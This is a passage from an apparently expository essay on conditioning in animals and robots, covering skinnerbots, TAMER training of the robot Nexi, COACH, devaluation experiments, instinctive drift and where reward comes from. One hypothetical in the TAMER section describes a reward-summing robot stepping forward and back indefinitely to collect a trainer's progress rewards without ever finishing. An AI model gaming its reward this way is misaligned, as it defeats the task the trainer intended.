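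The program can have several reinforcers at once, and it gives them priorities. When it could act to obtain either of two reinforcers, it pursues the more important one.

In simulation, the program learned delayed matching to sample over 170 trials, which Touretzky and Saksida divided into four stages like those used with animals. It created about 300 predictors, although the task needs as few as ten. A table that a designer had filled in with exactly the right states would be less wasteful, but choosing those states is the hardest part of the problem.

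The program also developed superstitious behavior. If it happened to make an irrelevant movement before the reinforcer arrived, the movement could become part of a predictor, and the program would keep making it. Skinner had described something similar in pigeons that received food at fixed intervals whatever they did. Such habits are hard to lose because the reward does follow each time, and the learner can find out that the movement is unnecessary only by leaving it out and seeing whether the reward still comes.

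This gives a skinnerbot more to work with than a learned value, which represents only an amount of reward. A predictor links an action in a certain situation to a particular event, such as the sound of the pump, and the priorities rank those events. A ranking of outcomes that helps to select actions has at least the basic structure of a preference. But it may not respond as a preference would when an outcome loses its worth. If the drink became worthless, the program would reduce its effort at once only if this also lowered the priority of the pump noise. Otherwise it would keep working for the noise until its counts had changed.

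### Amelia and the toys

Touretzky and Saksida also trained a real mobile robot, Amelia, an RWI B21 with a gripper and a colour video camera. Amelia had to sort pink and green toys, and a human trainer rewarded it by pressing a button.

Timing proved to be a problem, because a program that credits whatever came just before the reinforcer depends on the trainer delivering it at the right moment. In a simulation, the reward can arrive on the step that earned it. A robot with a gripper takes time to act, and a person takes time to see what it has done and respond. If the robot has started to turn away by then, the program may credit the turn instead of what the robot did with the toy. Animal trainers have the same difficulty, which is one reason they use a brief sound, such as a click, as a conditioned reinforcer. They can make the sound at the exact moment of success and give the food afterwards.

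In *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, Saksida and Touretzky (1997) argue that an animal brings a good deal of knowledge to every new task. They started the robot Amelia with one innate behaviour, pursuing objects, rather than with random movements, and trained several tasks as variations on that behaviour. In this process, which they called behaviour editing, the program changes the size or direction of an existing behaviour, or alters it in some other way, until it becomes a new routine. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky, 1997) gives a fuller account. It defines an innate behaviour as a sequence of actions together with the conditions that allow each action to start, and describes several mechanisms that can edit it. The model reproduced some basic phenomena of animal learning.

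The programmers had already given Amelia a tendency to go after objects, and the trainer's rewards redirected it. A complete explanation of why Amelia went to a green toy would therefore have to include both the button presses and this built-in tendency. Animal trainers have long relied on existing tendencies too, since a pigeon pecks before anyone teaches it to peck a particular spot.

The project has since ended, but Touretzky continued to demonstrate conditioning on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. *Tekkotsu as a Framework for Robot Learning Research*, by Touretzky and Tira-Thompson, describes one demonstration in which the robot pressed either the left or the right side of a keyboard, and a sound and a change in the colour of a ball on a screen indicated whether it had won. In another, a thumbs-up gesture, which served as the reward, came a few seconds after a red ball or a blue ball appeared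 alone, but not after both appeared together.

The plain Rescorla-Wagner rule can't solve the second problem. After training on single balls, red and blue each have a strength of about 1, so together they predict a reward of 2 when the true reward is 0. Lowering both strengths corrects the prediction for the pair but makes the predictions for the single balls too low. Treating the pair as a third cue with a strength of −2 solves this, because the total for both balls is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. AIBO's program combined cues of this kind with temporal-difference learning. The thumbs-up was an odd primary reinforcer, since it has no connection with anything a robot dog needs and worked only because the programmers had chosen it as a reward.

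### Robots rewarded by people

Amelia's trainer was an expert who knew how the program worked. Knox and Stone (2008) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) to let people train a machine without knowing anything about its learning algorithm. The trainer watches the machine and gives approval or disapproval, which the program turns into numbers. The method was fast in its first tests, which were on computer tasks. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) report that TAMER learned to clear an average of 50 lines per game of Tetris in fewer than five games, while algorithms without a human trainer took tens or hundreds of games to reach that level.

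Its speed comes from an assumption about people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward reflects only what has just happened, and the algorithm has to work out the later consequences. A human trainer who sees a robot turn towards the correct door already knows that the turn will pay off later, and presses the button now. TAMER therefore treats each press as a full verdict on recent behaviour. It learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

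a = argmax R̂(s, a)

R̂ is the learned prediction of the trainer's reward, and "argmax" picks the action with the largest predicted reward. The formula has no term for the next state, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A TAMER robot therefore gives no weight to what its action will lead to, and relies on the trainer to consider those consequences when giving reward.

A robot that adds up future rewards can end up never finishing a task when a human trainer rewards its progress. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards a door and nothing for steps back. Five steps forward would earn 5 and end the task. The robot could earn far more by stepping forward and back indefinitely, and it would never arrive. A TAMER robot avoids this problem because it never compares totals. But its trainer has to show approval all along the route, because the robot can't find its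 own way from a reward given only at the door.

### Nexi's tantrum

Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that researchers use to study interaction with people. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The only information it had was its distance from an object the trainer carried and the angle to that object. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

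Knox and colleagues accounted for late presses by assuming that a person takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. If Nexi switched from turning to driving 0.4 seconds before a press, a delay longer than 0.4 seconds would mean the trainer was reacting to the turn, and a shorter one would mean the drive. The longer delays make up two thirds of the range, so the program gives the turn two thirds of the credit and the drive one third.

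To predict the reward for an action, the program finds the most similar situations in which Nexi has already tried that action and averages the rewards. With nine past examples, it uses the three closest. The more a past situation differs from the current one, the more the program shrinks its reward towards zero before averaging. If the three rewards were +1, +1 and −1, at distances of 0, 0.2 and 1 on the program's scale, they count as 1, 0.9 and −0.5, and the prediction is their average, about 0.47. The shrinking prevents a few early punishments from making Nexi avoid an action in every situation.

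The same program learned five behaviours. Only the trainer's presses and the way the trainer moved the object differed.

| Behaviour | What Nexi does | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turns to the object, drives up to it and stops | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approaches and stops about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turns until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
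| Toy tantrum | Stays still when the object is close in front, otherwise turns from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Moves as if the object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These figures are for successful sessions, all with the first author as trainer. Many earlier sessions had failed, nearly always because the program's information didn't match what the trainer saw. Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so the trainer could reward the wrong one. When the object left the view of the tracking cameras, the program went on using its last known position while the trainer rewarded Nexi for reacting to the real one. An alarm for lost tracking solved the second problem, and training then succeeded for the last four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Knox and colleagues mention a related finding by Crick and others. Human demonstrators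 who saw only what the robot could sense performed the task worse than people with a full video feed, but the robot learned more from the first group.

Nexi's tantrum took under five minutes of button presses to train and consists of a map from distance and angle to predicted reward. The robot learned to turn from side to side because the trainer approved of the turning, not because turning had ever brought the toy back. If the turning is evidence that Nexi wants something, it wants something other than the toy. A visitor who watched the trained robot would still probably say that it likes the object in the first case, dislikes it in the third and wants its toy back in the fourth.

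Approval is a better candidate than the toy for what Nexi wants, since its program explicitly chooses whichever movement it predicts will earn the most approval. This differs from the policy gradient, where reward shapes the policy but nothing in the policy has to predict reward. However, Nexi's predictions cover only four movements. It can turn, drive or wait, but it can't coax the trainer or look for a more generous one. Its training could not have revealed whether it was after approval in general, because it had no other way of getting any.

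### What people mean by a reward

TAMER assumes that a trainer will always give the same action in the same situation the same rating. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that people don't do this. The experimenters showed people a series of good, average or bad performances and found that their feedback depended on how well the learner had been doing. Similarly, a parent claps when a toddler takes a wobbly step, but wouldn't clap for the same step a year later.

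Reinforcement learning already had a quantity with this property, called the advantage. It is the learned value of an action minus the average value of what the policy currently does in that state. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0. If the learner picks each half the time, its average is 0.5, so the better action has an advantage of 0.5. When it picks the better action nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.9 and the advantage falls to 0.1. Once it always picks the better action, the advantage is 0, even though the action is still worth 1.

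The 2017 paper therefore introduced an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which treats a person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that the human takes the place of the critic, the part of such an algorithm that normally computes the prediction error. In its simplest form, the update is the policy gradient with the human's number h where the reward used to be:

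θ ← θ + αh∇log π(a | s)

With this algorithm, a person taught a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot several behaviours, including navigating and following.

Under this formula, a learned behaviour does not extinguish when the trainer falls silent, because h is then 0 and the policy does not change. A pigeon that stops getting food will eventually stop pecking, but a COACH robot keeps doing what it has learned even though its learning is switched on. To get rid of a behaviour, the trainer has to disapprove of it or approve of something else in its place. This is sensible if the trainer is silent because the robot has already learned the behaviour, but it would be a bad design for an animal whose food may run out.

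COACH also depends on people giving the kind of feedback it assumes. The original paper showed that when feedback depends on the learner's current policy, COACH settles on a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of feedback: whether the action was the right one, how good its immediate result was, and how it compared with the learner's usual behaviour. They found that COACH can end up with a worse policy than necessary under each, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three. What a robot should learn from a press of +1 therefore depends on what the trainer meant by it, and an algorithm has to assume some meaning before it can learn.

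Some researchers avoid the question by asking trainers for corrections. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) use another method called COACH, in which the trainer corrects the robot's actions as it performs them, without a reward function. The method worked on two simulated problems and one real robot, and it learned to drive a simulated car and balance a pole faster than deep reinforcement learning did. If such a robot ends up with anything like a preference, a history of reward cannot explain it.

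### Robots that start with a repertoire

Park, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning*, doubt that mainstream reinforcement learning is operant conditioning. They compare it to evolution, because it needs enormous numbers of attempts and produces brittle behaviour. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of up to 200 years of play, and a program trained on the Atari game Breakout may fail if someone moves the paddle by a few pixels. Park and colleagues propose a test called the "Virtual Skinner Box". Engineers first train a simulated animal in basic skills with conventional reinforcement learning, then present it with a new lever and a light. The animal passes if it learns the new rule in fewer than about ten trials.

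Ten trials is a strict standard that real animals don't always meet. Mice in experiments by Burke and colleagues needed 94 pairings to learn about a tone when the pairings came a minute apart. But Park and colleagues' two phases describe fairly well how robotics has developed since. The main difference is that engineers now often teach basic skills through demonstrations, then use reward to improve the robot's performance.

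Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on jobs such as inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). People gave demonstrations at the start and took over the controls when an attempt was going wrong. The reward came from a classifier, a small network trained on labelled camera images to tell success from failure. After one to two and a half hours of practice on the real robots, they succeeded nearly every time, on average about twice as often as robots that had only imitated people.

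Other groups start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *ConRFT*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a model with reinforcement learning on eight real tasks and reported an average success rate of 96.3 per cent after 45 to 90 minutes of practice per task. That is quick compared with AlphaStar, but an hour of attempts lasting a few seconds each is still many more than ten trials.

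The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, let its model practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or failure. The robot lost one point at every time step, which rewarded speed, and many more if it failed. A second network learned to estimate the total still to come. If its estimate rose from −300 to −250 over ten steps, the robot had lost 10 points but its expected remaining total had improved by 50, so those steps went 40 points better than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

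The engineers give these judgements to the policy in an unusual form, as short text labels that mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected. They train the model to reproduce each action given its label, and when the robot is at work they always supply the label for "better". In the plain policy gradient, reward is never an input to the policy, whereas here the policy receives a label derived from reward. But in daily use the label never changes and arrives before the robot acts, so it functions more like a standing instruction to do well than like a food pellet.

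### With the learning switched off

In all these cases, someone chose what would count as reward. Walter wired an attraction to light into his tortoises, and Dorigo and Colombetti wrote a program that gave out the points. On Nexi's remote, one button meant +1 and the other −1. If an engineer had swapped those numbers, the robot would have learned to do whatever the trainer disapproved of, whereas relabelling a rat's food would not change what the rat finds rewarding.

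Engineers also control whether the robot learns at all. Nexi's remote had a third button for this. With training off, the robot kept acting on what it had learned, but approval and disapproval no longer changed it. Switching learning off is equivalent to setting the learning rate α to 0, which makes every correction zero. In the earlier example of the rat, the click would then keep its learned value of 0.875 even after four thousand trials without food. Learning was also off in the frozen modules in Milan. Walter's method was cruder. In the tortoise, the same circuit did the learning and stored what was learned, so cutting it out removed both and left an ordinary tortoise.

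A robot in this state can't undergo extinction, so it would go on pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward forever. This could mean that it has no preference, or that it has one but can't learn that pressing the lever has stopped working. Similarly, a woman who lost the ability to form new memories tonight would still prefer tea to coffee tomorrow, but she might keep visiting a café that had closed because she couldn't update her beliefs about it.

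A frozen policy can still respond to changing needs. If the rubbish robot's state includes its battery level, it can ignore the charger when the battery is full and head for it when the battery is low, with no learning in between. An observer would see the robot seek the charger according to need, much as a rat seeks food. But the designer or the training must have put that sensitivity into the policy beforehand. If the charger began to damage the battery, and the policy had no input that registered the damage, the robot would keep returning to the charger until an engineer switched the learning back on.

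## What does conditioning leave unexplained about what animals want?

A robot with its learning switched off will go back to a charger that has begun to damage it, but a rat can adjust when a reward becomes harmful. If a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets and then falls ill after eating the same pellets elsewhere, it later presses less, even though nothing unpleasant has ever followed a press. On a simple reading of the law of effect, it should press as much as before.

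Since 1930, psychologists have collected results that fit the law of effect poorly. Newer learning algorithms can reproduce some of these results, but others are still hard to reproduce.

### Rats that learned a maze for nothing

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choices. One group found food at the end every day, and another found none until day 11. *Latent learning of a maze*, Macmillan's textbook summary, reports that on day 12 the second group did as well as the rats that had been fed every day, and continued to do so. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the runs without food but had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

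A plain Q-learner could not learn the maze without reward, because every prediction error would be 0 and all its values would still be 0 after ten days. The first meal would raise only the value of the last move before the food, and each later run would extend the improvement one choice further back through the maze.

Most psychologists of the time thought of learning much as Thorndike had. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sights and smells to outgoing movements. Tolman thought the rat had something more like a map.

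Behaviourists have a reply. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the usual conclusion that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement and that only a map can explain the results. It also objected to the textbooks' portrayal of Skinner as believing that all learning is a bond between stimulus and response and requires reinforcement. Tolman may have been misread as well. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) disputes that his 1948 paper renounced behaviourism. Being let out of a maze is probably a mild reinforcer, which could explain why the unrewarded rats improved a little before day 11. That does not explain the overnight jump, unless behaviourists also accept that a rat can learn something and not yet act on it, which concedes much of what Tolman argued.

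### Taste goes with illness, and light with pain

John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some rats then got an electric shock to the feet, and others became ill from radiation or a lithium injection. When the experimenters later tested the cues separately, the shocked rats mostly avoided the light and noise, while the rats that had been ill mostly avoided the sweet taste.

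Rats learn faster about taste than about light when the outcome is illness, but faster about light when the outcome is a shock. The full Rescorla-Wagner formula can't produce this reversal, because its learning rate is the product of two numbers, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for how powerful the outcome is. If taste has the larger number, rats should learn faster about it whatever the outcome. The formula needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and outcome, which a programmer can easily supply. But in the rat, those rates seem to come from its ancestry more than from its own rewards.

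Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and flavour of food pellets as the two cues, and got the same pattern. A better criticism was that the original experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights, without the rats learning to connect either cue with what followed it. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) recounts that he and Van Miller found both temporary effects to be real. They then gave every conditioned rat both an illness and a shock, on different days, with only one of them following the cue. The pattern was just as strong after a single pairing.

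Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, whereas Thorndike thought a delay of five hundred seconds would prevent his cat from learning. Domjan notes that nobody has found other kinds of learning that work over such long delays. The effect also gave researchers studying motivation a convenient way to make a rat averse to a food without involving the lever.

### Spoiling the pellet

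In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) had hungry rats press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type free. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats access to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. General sickness cannot explain this, because both groups had been made sick, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. It matters just as much that the test left out the food. If a press had produced a disgusting pellet, even an animal with only stimulus-response bonds could have learned on the spot to stop.

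The result favours Tolman over Thorndike, whose stimulus-response bonds do not include the food and so would not reflect a change in it. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that Tolman's view also predicts that animals should press less when pressing no longer affects whether the food comes.

When a rat presses a lever less after the food it was working for loses its appeal, the lever may have become a little disgusting because the rat had seen it along with the food. The rat could then avoid the lever without knowing what pressing does. In 1996 Anthony Dickinson and others trained rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. After one food lost its appeal, the rats cut down on the push that had earned it. An unpleasant pole would have discouraged both pushes equally, so the rats must have linked each push with its own food.

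### Why a stored value fails the test

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the result in terms of two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learner, chooses actions using values it has already learned and stored. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and works out each action's value when it has to choose.

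A rat presses a lever and eats the pellet that drops. If eating is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a model-free learner and a model-based learner will both value the press at 0.9 after enough training. Now the pellets make the rat ill, so eating one is worth −1. The model-free learner has not yet had a chance to update its value for pressing, which is still 0.9, so it presses. The model-based learner works out the value of pressing from what would follow. Pressing produces a pellet, which it can eat for −1 or leave for 0. Leaving it is better, so pressing is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the learner has no reason to press.

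The same ability explains latent learning. During ten days without reward, a model-based learner can record where each turn leads. When food appears in the last box, the learner needs to add only that fact, and the values of all fourteen turns change the next time it calculates them.

Richer reinforcement learning can therefore explain both findings, but it takes more computation. Looking ahead through ten choices with two options each means considering 1,024 sequences, and errors in the model accumulate with each step. Using a stored value takes only one lookup, but that value is "divorced from the outcomes themselves", as Daw and colleagues put it, so it doesn't reflect what the food is now worth.

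### Too much practice

In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing to them. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it declines when its reward loses value, and a habit if it persists.

Brain damage can change whether a rat's lever pressing depends on the value of the food it earns. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to the food's value however long they train, while rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, are insensitive to it after even moderate training. Both groups still learn to press the lever. Daw and colleagues infer that a rat has a model-based and a model-free system that work in parallel, and that each can take over from the other.

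They propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's estimates are and relies on the more certain one. The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, because a single new fact affects every value at once. The model-free system learns slowly but adds no calculation errors. The model-based system should therefore control behavior early in training. The proposal also explains some otherwise puzzling exceptions.

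| Action and training | Does it decline when the food loses its worth? | Explanation by Daw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | Yes | Stored values are still unreliable |
| Lever press, long training | No | Stored values have become reliable, and looking two steps ahead adds errors |
| Two actions for two different foods, long training | Yes | The same experience has to cover more actions, so stored values stay unreliable |
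| Entering the food tray, long training | Yes | Looking one step ahead adds few errors |

The evidence in the last row is thin. The effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats, and few others have looked for it. Daw and colleagues tried to reproduce the general pattern of results, not fit the numbers, so a rival account that predicts the same pattern would explain the results equally well.

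This finding complicates the idea that reward can ground a preference. By the devaluation test, a longer history of reward weakens the rat's attachment to the food, the opposite of what one would expect. After 500 rewards, the rat presses the lever even though it now refuses the food, which is the only thing it has known the lever to produce.

Habits are harder to train in people than in other animals. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that volunteers who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas volunteers with one day's training cut back. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then tried to produce habits through long training in five experiments and failed in all five. Perhaps a few days in a laboratory is too little, or perhaps people stop and think when they notice that something has changed. Robert Hardwick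 and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols and then changed some of the pairings. Their well-practised volunteers fell back on the old keys when they had only a fraction of a second to answer, but seldom did so when they had longer. This suggests that long practice does build habits in people, but that they can usually override them if they have time, and an ordinary devaluation test gives them plenty.

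### Finding out that one dislikes the food

Even a goal-directed rat may not realise that it no longer likes a food until it tastes it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and fell ill once straight afterwards. Rats that tasted the sugar water again before their next session with the lever found it nasty and pressed less, while the rest pressed as usual. In the same way, someone who was once ill after eating oysters might happily book a table at an oyster bar and feel disgusted only when the plate arrives.

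Robert Rescorla's rats, by contrast, avoided the action that had earned the spoiled food without having to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how close the action came to the food. They trained sixteen rats to earn sugar water by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, with the order reversed for half the rats. After one bout of illness, the rats did less of the second action but no less of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

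They attribute this to two kinds of motivation. Near the food, cues associated with it attract or repel the rat directly, through classical conditioning. Farther away, the rat relies on its memory of how good the food was. A model-based learner can reproduce this if it updates the value it assigns to sugar water only when it tastes some. Its choices would then depend on a ranking of outcomes, as a preference requires, but that ranking could be out of date.

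### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that the brain produces wanting and liking separately, even though in everyday speech wanting something means expecting to like it. They use "liking" for the pleasure of having a reward and "wanting", always in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, which they also call incentive salience. This is narrower than wanting in the ordinary sense because it need not involve any plan or any belief about what will happen.

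Rats show whether they like a taste by licking their lips at sweet ones and gaping at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine make no effort to eat and will starve next to food, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is responsible for "wanting" and not for pleasure. They also denied that it is responsible for learning, but that claim has held up less well, because in later experiments stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

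*Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* describes the system behind "wanting" as large and robust and the one behind "liking" as small and fragile. On this theory, addiction comes from excessive "wanting," so an addict may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

Reinforcement learning formulas contain a number that corrects the learner and a number that guides its choices, but nothing that corresponds to liking. If Berridge and Robinson are right, an animal can have the equivalent of both and still get no pleasure from what it pursues, so finding both in a robot is no evidence that it feels pleasure.

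### The salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013; this is a different Robinson) briefly slid a metal lever into rats' cages, then gave the rats a dose of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated it and learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats' sodium, which almost never happens to laboratory rats on normal food. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them.

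Temporal-difference learning wrongly predicts that the lever would keep its negative value until the rats met it again and something good followed. Letting bodily need amplify existing motivation doesn't fix this, because the value has to become positive, and multiplying a negative value by a positive number leaves it negative. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* therefore lets the state of the body change a cue's value at the moment the animal meets the cue.

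A model-based learner can also manage the reversal if its reward function includes bodily need. It has learned that the lever comes before salt, and salt is now good. But the rats had no experience that could teach them that salt is good for a rat short of sodium. Somebody would have to build that into the learner beforehand, as evolution presumably did for the rat. The learner would still have no reason to bite the lever, since the salt had always come regardless of what the rats did.

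The salt rats also adjusted at once, while the sugar-water rats could adjust only after another taste. This is probably because the salt lever was a cue and not something the rats had to press. However, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that rats newly depleted of salt also work harder at actions that used to bring it, with no chance to taste it first, so salt may be a special case.

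### The pig that would not bank its coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for fairs, shops and television. By their own count they conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the failures, and its title plays on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*.

The Brelands trained a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, four or five for each helping of food. At first it worked briskly. Over weeks it began to drop the coins on the way, repeatedly rooting at them with its snout and tossing them in the air, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough to eat. The Brelands assumed it was not hungry enough and made it hungrier, but the rooting got worse. Pig after pig did the same. A raccoon that was supposed to put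 two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out, as raccoons do with crayfish. About a fifth of the chickens that were trained to peck a capsule down a slide dragged it into the cage instead and hammered it on the floor.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift. It is a bigger problem for the law of effect than a failure to learn, because these animals had learned an action that brought food promptly, then switched to one that took more effort and delayed the food. The Brelands blamed the assumption that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, ready to connect any action with any reward.

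These are trainers' anecdotes, with no control groups, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) pointed to classical conditioning as the likely cause. The coin regularly comes before food, so the pig begins to root at the coin as it would root for food. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that a food cue attracts an animal more strongly when it is hungry, which is what the Brelands saw when they cut the pig's rations. The rats gnawing at their salt lever seem to be another example.

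Skinner at first thought that the Brelands were deserting behaviour analysis, as Marian Breland recalls in an interview from CattleDog Publishing, though they later reconciled. He could reasonably have answered that he allowed for inherited behaviour, which he attributed to natural selection much as he attributed learned behaviour to reinforcement. But we still could not predict from this whether inherited or learned behaviour would prevail in a given pig. Reinforcement learning has the same gap. A Q-learning agent would soon learn that rooting delays the food, and stop rooting. To reproduce the pigs' drift towards rooting, a programmer would have to add a second process that makes a coin more attractive the more often it comes before food, and let that process override the learned values. A fixed instinct would not be enough, since the pigs carried their coins well for the first few weeks.

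### Paying children to draw

In all these experiments the reward was something the animal needed or enjoyed, and the action was a means of getting it. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) asked what reward does to an activity that people already value for its own sake. They picked about fifty nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and ribbon. Others drew and got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest drew and got nothing. A week or two later the pens were back in the classroom, with no prize for using them. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had got nothing and 18 per cent for those who had got the certificate as a surprise.

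Lepper and colleagues called this overjustification, and proposed that a child who draws for a prize comes to see drawing as something one does for prizes. Extinction does not explain the result. Suppose drawing is worth 1 to a child in itself and the certificate adds another 1. A Q-learner's value for drawing would climb towards 2 and, once the certificates stopped, sink back towards 1. It would never fall below the value for a child who had no certificate. The surprised children are also hard to explain this way, because they received the same reward after the same action.

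Researchers argued for years about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) pooled 96 experiments and found that reward did little harm overall. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) pooled 128 and found that expected, tangible rewards clearly reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation when the reward was simply for taking part. They objected that the earlier analysis had included boring tasks, where there was no interest to lose. In 2001, Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, pooled 145 studies in a paper whose title called the harm a myth. By then the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Both found that praise tends to increase interest, and that interest fell under conditions like those in the nursery school, where the task is enjoyable and the reward is tangible, promised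 in advance and not tied to doing well.

The behaviourists were therefore right that reward does not generally spoil interest, but their own analysis still shows the narrower effect. Neither stored values nor a model of what drawing leads to will produce that effect. A learner would have to treat the offer of a prize as evidence about the activity, or about itself, on the principle that people seldom pay others to do what is fun. One could build such a learner, and it would lose interest because of what it concluded about the reward. A learner that took the same certificate as a compliment could become more interested.

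## Where does reward come from, and what does it stand for?

The children in Lepper's nursery agreed to draw for a certificate with a gold seal because something in them made it worth having. The rubbish robot's algorithm receives a +1 when the robot picks up a can, because a person wrote that number into the reward function. A rat that eats a pellet gets a taste, a smell and later a fuller stomach, but no number, so even food needs something in the rat to make it worth having.

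In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) describe the reward paradox. A program that learns a video game receives the change in score through a dedicated input. A human player only sees the score on the screen, and it works as a reward only if the player already cares about it. An animal in nature receives no score, so it has to turn what it senses into reward itself.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, object to the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward arrives from the environment. In an animal, the reward signal comes from systems inside the body, such as the dopamine neurons. All rewards are internal in this sense, including the reward from food.

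There are several proposals about what sets these internal rewards. A useful test of each is whether it explains how someone could acquire a new final preference, which is a preference for something for its own sake, such as a miser's preference for money.

### Rewards that evolved

Reward in animals probably comes from evolution, since animals whose brains rewarded eating presumably left more descendants than animals whose brains did not. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated this idea with creatures that inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed the same for life. The action network controlled the creature's movements and learned from changes in that score. Creatures with a bad evaluation network learned the wrong things and tended to die. Populations with both learning and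 evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one.

Singh and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Suppose we have a certain kind of learner, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life, h. The optimal reward function is then:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

E is the average over the environments, so r* is the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness. The learner never receives F and learns only from r.

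In their main experiment, a simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. A meal kept hunger away for a single step, and a thirsty creature could not eat. Drinking earned no fitness, and thirst came back with probability 0.1 at each step. The creature learned by Q-learning, and the experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions to see which led to the most fitness.

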